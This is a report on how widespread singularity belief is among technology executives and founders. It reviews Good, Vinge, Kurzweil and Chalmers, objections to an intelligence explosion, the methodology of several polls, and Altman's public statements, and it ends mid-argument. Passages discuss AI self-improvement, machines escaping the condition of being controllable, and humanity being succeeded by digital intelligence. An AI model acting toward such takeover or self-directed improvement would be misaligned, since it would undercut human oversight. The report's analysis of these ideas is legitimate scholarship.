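# Singularity belief among technology leaders: how common it is and how it affects AI development

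## What the singularity is and what believing in it involves

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The idea came from mathematicians and science-fiction writers, and some of the people who fund and run artificial intelligence (AI) companies now believe in it, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) noted a loose use of the word, for any technological change so rapid that its results are unpredictable, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Between these is what he took to be the core sense, an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build more intelligent AI systems, which do the same in turn, whether or not each generation arrives faster than the last.

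*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Definitions differ over which humans and which tasks, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies one. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers sets the threshold at a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A *timeline* is a forecast of when some defined level of AI will arrive, and someone with "short timelines" expects it soon.

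### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism by the early 1960s. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that one could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. People could then teach this machine how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected explosive progress in science to follow.

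The better-known version came in 1965, when Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make. Many quotations of the passage, including Chalmers's, leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim, also often omitted, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

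The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good with the condition intact and thought that he had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large networks that wake up together with their users
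- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

All but the biological route depend largely on hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the word "singularity" because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He listed human extinction among the possible results, and he doubted that governments could prevent the singularity, because the economic and military advantages of each advance in automation would tempt somebody to go ahead.

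Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, popularised the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted the singularity for 2045. The date marks a much larger change than a machine overtaking a person. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's reasoning, he expected the computing capacity produced each year in the mid-2040s to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He ruled out the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. According to the cover text of his later book, AI will exceed human levels by the end of this decade, superintelligence will arrive in the 2030s, and people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045. When Science Friday, an American radio programme, asked him whether the singularity might come sooner, he said he was sticking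 with 2045.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. The period Vinge predicted has not ended yet, but it soon will. A missed date is evidence that the forecaster misjudged the timing, but it is much weaker evidence against the mechanism, which needs to be examined separately.

### Good's argument, step by step

Chalmers restated Good's paragraph as a formal argument, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. In his notation, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence.

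1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He qualifies every step of the argument with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, unwillingness to build such systems, or active efforts to prevent them. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a real quantity that can be compared between people and machines, which many people doubt. As a fallback, Chalmers proposed replacing intelligence with a narrower ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and asking whether the abilities people care about would increase with it.

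The equivalence premise assumes that nothing about human intelligence is beyond engineering. Chalmers gave two reasons to accept it. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people can in principle emulate a machine. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. Someone who thinks that a non-physical mind steers the brain can reject the argument at this premise.

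The extension premise rests on the assumption that whatever method produces AI will be easy to improve, but some methods are not. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, yet no amount of skill at it will produce a child more intelligent than any human so far. Copying a brain into software may have the same limit, since a more faithful copy is still a copy of that brain. Learning algorithms look more promising because programmers can usually refine them or run them for longer.

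The intelligence explosion depends on the amplification premise, which requires that an increase in intelligence always bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this requirement the *proportionality thesis*. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the chain. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow.

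A separate argument concerns the speed of computers. If AI designers doubled it every two years of their own working time, and then ran on the faster computers, the first doubling would take two calendar years, the next one year, and the next six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would stop this well short of infinity, but argued that the physical limits probably lie far above the human brain.

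### Objections to the self-improvement step

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) challenged the idea of an intelligence explosion, though he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves.

Some of Walsh's six objections are stronger than others. He argued that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who extrapolates from hardware alone, but Vinge had already made the same point with the same example, and Chalmers distinguished speed from intelligence from the start. Walsh also argued that physical law may cap intelligence, and that even computers whose power grows exponentially cannot run algorithms whose demands grow faster, or decide undecidable problems. But he conceded that the human brain may be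 far below any such cap, which leaves room for an intelligence explosion.

He also objected to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Human intelligence is only one range on a long spectrum, and humans may not be clever enough to build the machine that starts the process. This objection only partly weakens Chalmers's argument, because a system well below human level could start the process if it were good at improving itself. Whether anyone can build such a system is an open question.

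The objection from diminishing returns is harder to answer. Walsh pointed out that a system can improve itself infinitely many times and still have a ceiling. If each gain is half the one before, its intelligence never more than doubles. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), gave the example of computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put in far more labour and capital while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argued that giving the research to machines wouldn't solve the problem, because ideas in any field get harder to find once the easy ones are taken. He added that a single bottleneck can limit a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and one-tenth can't speed up, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.

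Chalmers anticipated this objection and partly answered it by arguing that proportionality need not hold forever, because a hundred or so good steps might be enough. But his evidence that it would hold even that long was thin. He cited Alan Turing, saying that Turing's modest advantage over the average person in design ability led to the computer. Thorstad replied that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries are most plentiful, and that Turing's advantage was probably not modest. Thorstad's case does not rule out an explosion, but it leaves the burden of proof on those who predict one, and the Turing example does not meet that burden.

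Walsh put most weight on the difference between being good at a task and being good at improving at it. By 2016 deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had transformed speech recognition, but he observed that people, rather than the algorithms themselves, had improved deep learning. Later events challenge this objection most, because by 2026 developers were reporting that their AI systems did part of their AI research. These reports weaken Walsh's observation but do not establish the proportionality thesis, because AI systems could write most of a company's code and run its experiments while each new model remained as hard to improve as the last. Better evidence would be AI improving faster as machines take over more of the research, without a matching rise in chips, money or staff to explain it.

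### Three claims that often travel together

Someone who says "I believe in the singularity" may be making up to three claims. The *timing claim* is that AI will exceed human intelligence within a stated, fairly short period. The *self-improvement claim* is that AI will then improve itself in an intelligence explosion. The *desirability claim* is that merging with such machines, or being succeeded by them, would be good. From here on, *singularity belief* means accepting both the timing claim and the self-improvement claim, whether or not the believer looks forward to the result.

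A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, as some hypothetical cases show. An investor might expect AI to outthink everyone within eight years, but also think that every further gain will need new power stations and chip factories, which will take as long to build as they do now. She accepts the timing claim but rejects the explosion. An engineer at an AI company might expect the explosion in 2033 and dread it because he sees no reason why the machines would keep people alive. He fully believes in the singularity but rejects the claim that it is desirable. A physicist may find Good's reasoning sound but expect the first human-level machine to be two centuries away. A founder could hope that his distant descendants will merge with machines, but expect neither fast progress nor an explosion.

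Real people are nearly as varied. Walsh resembles the investor, but with a longer timeline. Vinge shared much of the engineer's fear. Chalmers took the intelligence explosion seriously. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Kurzweil accepts the timing claim, and Fortune (2017) reported that he welcomes the day when computers surpass human intelligence, despite some possible downsides. He is harder to place on self-improvement, because he derives his date from growth in computing capacity, not from machines redesigning themselves.

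Asking leaders when AI will surpass people tests only the timing claim, so it is not enough on its own to count believers. A leader who answers "within five years" may think an intelligence explosion is nonsense.

### Transhumanism is something else

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, describes it as a philosophical worldview that has become a cultural movement. It overlaps with singularity belief, since Kurzweil wants both and both involve brain–computer links. But transhumanism is a view about what people ought to do, whereas singularity belief is a forecast. A transhumanist can therefore put all their hope in gene therapy and consider superintelligence a fantasy, while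 someone who expects the singularity can want no alterations to humans at all.

In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013), the sociologist James Hughes analyzed a reader survey by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. Almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported transhumanism alone, and a third supported neither. About a third of the transhumanists were therefore hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism, and Hughes noted that many transhumanists dismiss it as a religious belief.

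More than 400 readers answered the survey, according to the IEET. They chose to take part and were not selected to represent transhumanists in general, let alone people who run technology companies. Among the half who called themselves "technoprogressive", 91% were male and 91% were white. The survey is good evidence that people can hold one of the two outlooks without the other, even when they know both well, but poor evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

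It was also unclear what supporters of singularitarianism believed. Only 52% of them agreed that emerging technologies would cause abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2050, compared with 31% of everyone else. Hughes warned that support did not necessarily mean approval, because some singularitarians expect every singularity except their preferred one to be a disaster. The IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* initially reported that only 6% of respondents to an earlier reader poll thought a singularity was certain before mid-century. According to a correction, the polling software had reported how often people chose each statement relative to the other statements, so the 6% was not the share of readers who agreed.

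## Polls of technology executives and founders

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of technology leaders whether they believe in the singularity. The closest attempts are a journalist's poll of about 20 chief executives, a magazine's collection of remarks by well-known people, and a survey of the audience at an AI conference. All three relied on people who were easy to reach or interesting to quote, and their questions differed, so they can't be used to establish how common the belief is. A survey of technology founders on another subject avoided most of these problems.

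### A headcount in Boston

In the summer of 2012, the staff of Boundless, a Boston-area education startup, told the technology journalist Gregory Huang that they kept debating the singularity over lunch. He decided to find out whether other entrepreneurs took the idea seriously. For *Startups and the Singularity* (Huang, 2012), he surveyed about 20 chief executives of Boston-area technology companies, most of them startups, and a few other people he considered thought leaders. He asked whether they believed in "the Kurzweil-Vinge vision of the technological singularity" and, if so, whether it would occur in their lifetime.

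Xconomy, a technology news site, published the poll's results on 9 August 2012. One chief executive thought a singularity this century was unlikely. The poll predates the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, by three years, so it doesn't show what executives think now.

The replies ranged from "Hells yes!" to "Is Kurzweil a type of hot dog?" By Xconomy's count, about 55% of the chief executives were believers and 45% were not, but most of the believers did not expect the singularity in their lifetimes. If 11 of the 20 said yes, then at most five expected to live to see it. Singularity belief requires expecting it within "a fairly short period", and a lifetime is already a generous reading of that phrase, so no more than about a quarter of these executives could count as believers in that sense.

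Huang rightly called his poll "highly unscientific". He chose the executives himself and deliberately left out Silicon Valley, joking that it has a "Singularity University" (Kurzweil is one of its founders). He also skipped some people whose views he already knew, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Hugh Herr, an enthusiast for human augmentation. He quoted Ariel Diaz, the chief executive of Boundless, who called himself "a huge believer" and expected the singularity within his lifetime. The 55% may include Diaz, whose company had prompted the poll by talking about the singularity.

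It is hard to say whether all this raised or lowered the figure. Leaving out Silicon Valley lowered it if belief is more common there. Huang seems to have assumed so, but he had no numbers to support this.

The executives' reasons are more informative than the percentage. Rob May, of the data company Backupify, thought technology was changing faster than people could follow, and that no single person could master enough fields to keep innovation going. He expected the singularity to help, because augmented humans and machines would both reach new levels of mastery. Coach Wei, of the web company Yottaa, thought the singularity would take thousands of years if it happened at all. He argued that life had needed billions of years to reach its present complexity, and that technology was nowhere near advanced enough for people to understand even basic brain activity. Jason Jacobs, who ran the fitness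 company FitnessKeeper, expected machines to keep getting smarter but said the singularity would never come, because machines would never have a soul. Huang found no obvious connection between what the executives believed and the kind of company they ran.

### How far to trust 11 out of 20

Suppose, generously, that Huang had drawn 20 names at random from a list of all technology chief executives, and that 11 of them said yes. He could still have drawn an unusually credulous or unusually sceptical 20. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to allow for this. It gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the result. If p is the share who said yes, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), its two ends are:

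[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 20, this comes to 0.54 ± 0.20, or about 34% to 74%. Even a perfect random sample of 20 would be too small to show whether believers are a third of chief executives or nearly three-quarters.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 33% to 77% here, which is close enough to the Wilson interval. But it is unreliable in small samples when nearly everyone agrees. If all 20 had said yes, it would give 100% with no margin of error, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

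Nonresponse also makes the result uncertain. A few of the people Huang approached never replied, and he doesn't say how many, so any calculation has to assume a number. If a fraction r of those asked replied, and a share p of the repliers said yes, then the people who said yes make up rp of everyone asked. The views of the remaining 1 − r are unknown. The true share of believers among everyone asked therefore lies between rp, if none of the nonrepliers believes, and rp + (1 − r), if all of them do.

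If r = 0.6 and p = 0.55, then out of 100 people asked, 60 reply, 33 of them say yes, and the views of the other 40 are unknown. The true share among the 100 is therefore between 33% and 73%. This range is always 1 − r wide, so asking more people at the same response rate doesn't narrow it. With 10,000 people, the range would still be 33% to 73%, although the sampling error would be close to zero.

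Huang also reported that "a refreshing number of prominent people" weren't familiar enough with the singularity to comment. His two percentages add up to 100, so he must have either left these people out or counted them as non-believers, but he doesn't say which. Someone who has never heard of the singularity can't believe in the Kurzweil–Vinge vision of it, so leaving such people out would inflate the share of believers. For example, if there were 11 believers, nine sceptics and five people who didn't know who Kurzweil was, the share of believers would be 44% with those five included and 55% without them.

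Neither the Wilson interval nor the non-response range corrects for a hand-picked sample. The Wilson interval assumes that the people asked were chosen at random. The non-response range doesn't require random selection, but it covers only the people on the list, so it can't be generalized to other executives and founders if the journalist chose the names himself.

Suppose 30% of all technology chief executives believe in the singularity, but 55% of those a Boston journalist knows do, perhaps because people who like big ideas also like talking to journalists. If he polls 20 of his contacts, about 11 will say they believe in it. If he could poll 2,000 of them and every one replied, about 1,100 would say so. The Wilson interval would narrow to 53–57% and the non-response range would shrink to zero, but the estimate would still be about 25 percentage points too high.

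### Sorting people into believers and sceptics

Even a poll with a well-drawn sample has to sort opinions into categories, and opinions about the singularity are hard to sort. The clearest example is in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large association of engineers. The issue was devoted to the singularity and included remarks from ten "tech luminaries", six of whom had founded, run or invested in technology companies. The table gives all ten answers, as they appear in Andy Ross's edited copy of the special report, and compares each with the two claims that make up singularity belief.

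| Respondent | Answer in brief | Timing claim | Self-improvement claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Bell, researcher at Microsoft | Basically supports the notion, but has trouble seeing the steps that would lead to it | Gives no date | Unsure |
| John Casti, systems researcher | The idea is sound, and the only real issue is the time frame | Leaves it open | Seems to accept it |
| Esther Dyson, technology investor | Is interested in a singularity that comes from biology, not machines | Doesn't address it | Doesn't address it |
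| Jim Fruchterman, founder and chief executive of Benetech | Plausible, in that the rate of technological change will shift greatly | Gives no date | Doesn't address it |
| Eric Hahn, entrepreneur and investor | An exciting problem, but better health and education for people matter more | Doesn't address it | Doesn't address it |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing and cofounder of Numenta | Machines more intelligent than humans may come quickly, but runaway growth never will | May accept it | Rejects it |
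| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Might happen someday, but probably not in the next couple of centuries | Rejects it | Doesn't address it |
| Gordon Moore, cofounder of Intel | Sceptical; unlikely, at least for a long time | Rejects it | Doesn't address it |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | There is not the slightest reason to believe in it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| T. J. Rodgers, founder and chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor | Doesn't believe in it; if it were there, we would have seen it by now | Rejects it | Rejects it |

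None of the ten clearly accepts both claims. Five are different kinds of sceptic, Bell and Casti are sympathetic but give no date, and Fruchterman accepts only a weak version. Hahn and Dyson mostly discuss other topics.

Hawkins thought people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps soon. But he denied that runaway growth in intelligence was possible, because exponential growth uses up resources exponentially and because intelligence depends on training and experience as well as brain size. A pollster who asked only when AI will surpass people might record him as a believer, even though he firmly rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion.

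Moore said he was a sceptic but didn't know why. He then explained that human evolution involved much more than intellect, such as being able to manipulate one's fingers, and that he didn't see machines closing that gap even if they became "intellectually more capable than humans". His stated reason therefore leaves open whether machines will surpass human intellect, which is what most singularity forecasts are about. Future Timeline (2023), a website about predictions, described his doubt as somewhat ironic. It quoted a member of a large online singularity forum who said that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, "practically gave rise to this community".

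Like Huang's executives, the ten luminaries are not a representative sample, and the introduction to the issue did not explain how the editors picked them. The editors also made their own opinion clear. The introduction, IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, rejected the idea that some people now alive will live indefinitely, saying "we all know it's wrong". It explained that, with a few exceptions, the writers of the main articles had neither embraced nor rejected the singularity in public. Choosing writers this way is sensible for a debate but would be a poor way to measure belief, because it excludes most people with a known opinion.

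The same issue carried a separate "Who's Who", which Nanowerk News (2008) announced as a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics". The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that it labeled him a true believer who thinks the singularity will happen within 30 years. He pointed out that it also quoted him, correctly, as giving less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033. Both could be true if he put the odds above 50% by 2038, but "true believer" is a bad description of someone who thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within 25 years. The editors had Bostrom's probability and still mislabeled him, which is a reason to be wary of any count for which the original answers are missing.

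Asking for dates helps somewhat, but the answers can still be hard to compare. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked another hand-picked group of ten when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil said 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought machines might need another 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. The economist Robin Hanson said within a century or so if people manage to copy brains into software, and two to four centuries if they don't. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, thought it would be a while before anyone could answer the question properly. These answers can't be meaningfully averaged, partly because Hanson's is conditional and Puri gave no number.

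Brooks, by then the chairman of the robot maker Rethink Robotics, changed the question to when robots would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and answered that it would take well over 100 years. In his article for the 2008 issue he had said only that he strongly suspected machines with human-like cognition and consciousness wouldn't arrive before 2030. The two statements are consistent, but someone classifying forecasts in a hurry could easily have recorded the 2008 one as a prediction for the 2030s, even though it gave only a lower limit and not the date he expected.

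Huang's yes-or-no question had the same problem. Kurzweil and Vinge disagreed about when the singularity would happen and how much to fear it, so it isn't obvious whose version a "yes" endorsed. Huang also told his readers that it included merging with computers and possibly uploading minds. Mike Tuchen, who ran the security company Rapid7, told Huang that he did not believe in a singularity as Vinge predicts it, and that he didn't see rapid progress "as inevitably causing a cataclysm". His answer seems at least partly to reject the bad outcome, which is a separate question from whether AI will overtake people. Iker Marcaide, of the payments startup peerTransfer, said that nothing in this field was really impossible, which could count as a yes, a no or an abstention.

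Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who runs his own software company, is even harder to classify, and I can't think of a poll option that would fit his view. In Huang's follow-up, *Stephen Wolfram on the Singularity*, Wolfram said there would be no single dramatic moment when technology surpasses humans. He expected automation to do an incredible amount. People would still have to decide what it was for, but the technology would also influence what they thought of doing. He added that it would be complicated to say whether the technology was "in charge".

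### A conference of AI founders

The polls of the Boston executives and the magazine's luminaries predate the current AI industry. A newer survey comes from the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a San Francisco conference co-hosted by the newsletter Newcomer and Volley. Heath (2025) reported in *What insiders really think about the AI race* that more than 300 people at the November 2025 event answered an anonymous survey. Most were founders of AI companies. Investors were the next largest group, followed by others in the industry, such as product leaders and engineers, and members of the media.

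That is about fifteen times as many people as Huang counted, and they are far closer to the technology. If they were a random sample of some larger group, the sampling error would be under six percentage points. But the organisers selected the audience, and people who have staked their careers or money on AI probably expect more from it than technology executives in general. The figures also combine founders' answers with those of investors and journalists.

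The response rate is uncertain too. Renbarger, Weber and Dotan (2025) wrote in their own account of the day, *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears as the Industry Enters a Practical Phase*, that "300-plus" founders and investors attended. Heath gave roughly the same figure for the number who answered the survey. Either almost everyone responded, which would be remarkable, or attendance and responses were confused in one of the two accounts.

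The survey asked in which year an expert panel would declare AGI, and the most common answer was reportedly 2030. Heath's list of results is available only to subscribers, and neither the free part of his article nor the organisers' summary confirms the figure.

Even if the figure is right, it is easy to misread, because a forecast of when a panel will declare AGI is partly a forecast of how the panel will behave. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and then two years of argument among the experts would answer 2030. So would someone who thinks real AGI is decades away but expects the panel to accept a weaker standard by then under commercial pressure. The answer also depends on the panel's definition of AGI, which respondents would have to guess unless the survey supplied it.

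The most common answer, 2030, may have come from only a small share of respondents. If the replies were spread over ten different years plus "never", 2030 could have come first with 15% of them. A founder who expects AGI in 2030 also may not expect AI to exceed human intelligence soon afterwards, or an intelligence explosion to follow. The survey could therefore offer at best indirect evidence about the timing claim.

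On stage, many guests were bullish about how fast AI was improving. In the survey, respondents predicted that OpenAI's revenue would grow by only $10 billion in 2026, from a projected $20 billion in 2025. Renbarger and colleagues took this as a sign that some guests were more cautious in private. The comparison is loose, because the speakers were a small part of the audience and doubts about one company's sales are not doubts about AI. Still, it is a reason to prefer anonymous answers to public ones when people have something to sell, though not a reason to think the anonymous answers are more accurate.

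### A random sample of founders

In 2017, two academics and a journalist surveyed technology founders and chief executives about politics (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018, *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*). Their *sampling frame*, the list of people from whom a survey draws its respondents, was Crunchbase, a professionally run database of people in the technology industry. They drew a random sample of 8,499 people whom Crunchbase listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives.

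They ran small exploratory surveys on some of these people, then wrote down their predictions and planned tests before collecting the main data. In the last week of February 2017 they contacted a new group of 4,245, of whom 691 (16%) replied. They excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, leaving 603. The respondents' companies had together raised more than $19.6 billion, and most respondents said they were millionaires.

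The survey had a 16% response rate, and 75% of the founders who responded said they had supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election. By the worst-case calculation, which allows for any answers from the other 84%, the true share among everyone approached could be anywhere from 12% to 96%. The response rate was still better than the 7% that the same team got from political donors, and few surveys of busy people would produce a narrow range by this calculation.

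The study is still informative despite the people who didn't answer, because the names came from a database and Broockman and colleagues could compare those who answered with the whole list. The two matched closely on many characteristics. The main difference was that founders of companies that had since shut down were under-represented, probably because their email addresses no longer worked. Reweighting the answers to correct for measurable differences did not change the results. Records of campaign donations, which don't depend on anyone answering a survey, also showed the industry leaning heavily towards the Democrats.

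This check makes the extremes of the 12–96% range very hard to believe. It doesn't prove that the founders who didn't respond thought like those who did, since people can differ in ways that databases don't record. Huang couldn't run such a check because he had no list.

The results also contradicted popular accounts, which often portray technology entrepreneurs as libertarians. Only 23.5% of the founders agreed that they would like to live in a society where government provides nothing except national defence and police, compared with 62.5% of Republicans in the general public. Most founders supported higher taxes on the rich and universal healthcare, and most also opposed regulating business tightly, a combination that was rare in every other group surveyed. The industry's best-known libertarians were therefore a poor guide to what most founders believed. The few famous believers in the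 singularity, who get most of the attention, could also be unrepresentative.

The survey doesn't show how common singularity belief was among its respondents, because none of the items in the study's scales concerned AGI, superintelligence or the singularity. Its questions covered social issues, redistribution, globalisation and regulation, along with attitudes such as authoritarianism and racial resentment. The question closest to AI was about regulating self-driving cars.

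A similar survey on the singularity would not be hard to design. With 600 replies, the sampling error would be about four percentage points. The survey should ask separately by what year, if ever, respondents expect AI to exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work; how likely it is that such AI would then improve itself faster and faster; and whether merging with it or giving way to it would be good. Respondents should be able to give probabilities, so that uncertain people don't have to be classed as believers or non-believers, and to say that they have no opinion. Academics have several times put questions like the first two to AI researchers, most of whom don't run companies.

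The list would need updating, since a database from 2013 misses nearly every company that now leads in AI. Even with a current list, a random sample of founders would give the head of a ten-person payroll company the same weight as the head of OpenAI, and would include far more founders of small companies because there are thousands of them. That is the right method for learning what the industry thinks, but perhaps a few dozen people decide how the most advanced AI systems are built and funded, and a sample of 600 could easily include none of them. A proper survey of that group would question every member by name, and most of them might be guarded because their investors, regulators and competitors would read the answers.

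## What prominent technologists have said in public

The few dozen people who build and fund the most advanced AI are unlikely to fill in a survey about the singularity, but many of them talk about it on podcasts, blogs and social media. A researcher can estimate how common the belief is among them by *coding* these remarks, which means sorting each person's statements into fixed categories under written rules. This doesn't require their cooperation, and anyone who doubts a classification can check the original statement. But coding is easy to do badly, and it measures only what people publicly say they believe.

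The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down a rule that settles who is on the list, before looking at anyone's views.
2. Search each person's interviews, posts and speeches for statements on the timing, self-improvement and desirability claims.
3. For each claim, record that the person accepts it, rejects it or has made no clear statement.
4. Attach a dated source in the person's own words to every "accepts" and "rejects".

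A researcher who starts with the names that come to mind will mostly list believers, because people like Ray Kurzweil come to mind for their belief in the singularity.

The third step needs a test for whether a statement is clear. A strict test is whether the speaker would have to retract the statement to deny the claim. For example, someone who has said "AI will outthink all of us by 2031" would have to retract it to deny the timing claim, but someone who has said "the future is going to be insane" could deny all three claims without retracting anything.

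### Six companies and a new word

On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* named them as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The list is convenient for this report because nobody compiled it with the singularity in mind.

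Brockman is OpenAI's president and Sam Altman is its chief executive, so a list of the people who signed differs from a list of the chief executives of the companies that signed. With six names, each person accounts for 17 percentage points. The researcher has to choose a rule before comparing the two men's public statements. The example here uses chief executives, so it includes Altman. Either rule leaves out Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, who attended but did not sign.

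On the same day as the accord, President Trump ordered government agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, so the phrase in the accord's title is not evidence of belief. Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* pointed out that this stretches the term to cover today's AI as well. Musk adopted it within days. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that he declared "SI" the better term and agreed to put it in the name of one of his companies. Since then, coders have had to work out whether a speaker who uses the phrase means a future machine or a current chatbot.

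### Altman on the merge and the takeoff

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess what year humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He added that people used to call this the singularity, but many now seemed to avoid the name because the prospect felt uncomfortable and real. If he was right, searching transcripts for "singularity" will miss some believers.

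He used "merge" very broadly. He thought the merge had started a few years earlier, since phones told people what to do and search engines decided what they thought. In future it could mean electrodes in the brain, or it could mean that everyone became "really close friends with a chatbot". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and it would be better if everyone belonged to one team. The alternative he described was that humanity would act as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.)

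By 2025, Altman was much more definite about timing. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He counts as accepting the timing claim because denying it would contradict that statement.

Whether Altman described self-improving AI is harder to judge. He argued that existing AI tools help researchers find new ideas and build better AI, which then helps them further. He wrote that progress would obviously be much faster if AI let people do a decade's research in a year or a month. He also imagined robots building more robots, chip factories and data centres. But he distinguished the present situation, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", from an AI system updating its own code without human help.

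The comparison to a larva suggests that he expects a mature form to follow, and he also predicted that technological progress would keep accelerating. This is just enough to classify him as accepting the self-improvement claim. Someone applying a stricter standard could object that he presented the fastest scenario only as a conditional and described the whole process as a smooth curve that people would find manageable to live through.

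Some press coverage was less careful. In a picture caption, Fortune (2025) reported Altman as writing that humanity had passed the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself". Altman did write that we are past the event horizon, but he did not define it that way, and his essay describes people using AI to improve AI. A researcher who coded the caption would have recorded a much firmer claim than Altman made.

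In July 2026 Altman said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts his version with Kurzweil's. Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, whereas Altman thinks the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. The remark adds little to the coding of his views, because under his gradual definition almost any new AI ability could count as a sign that the singularity has arrived.

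### Does Altman hope for human extinction?

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* paraphrases Altman's essay *The Merge* in its subtitle: "The CEO of OpenAI thinks human extinction is a best-case scenario." If that were accurate, Altman would hold the most extreme form of the desirability claim. Readers can check the paraphrase against the essay, which is short and public.

The argument in the Truthdig article has four steps:

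1. Altman thinks a merge is the best case.
2. A real merge means that people become digital minds running on computers.
3. Digital minds would no longer belong to the human species.
4. So Altman's best case is human extinction.

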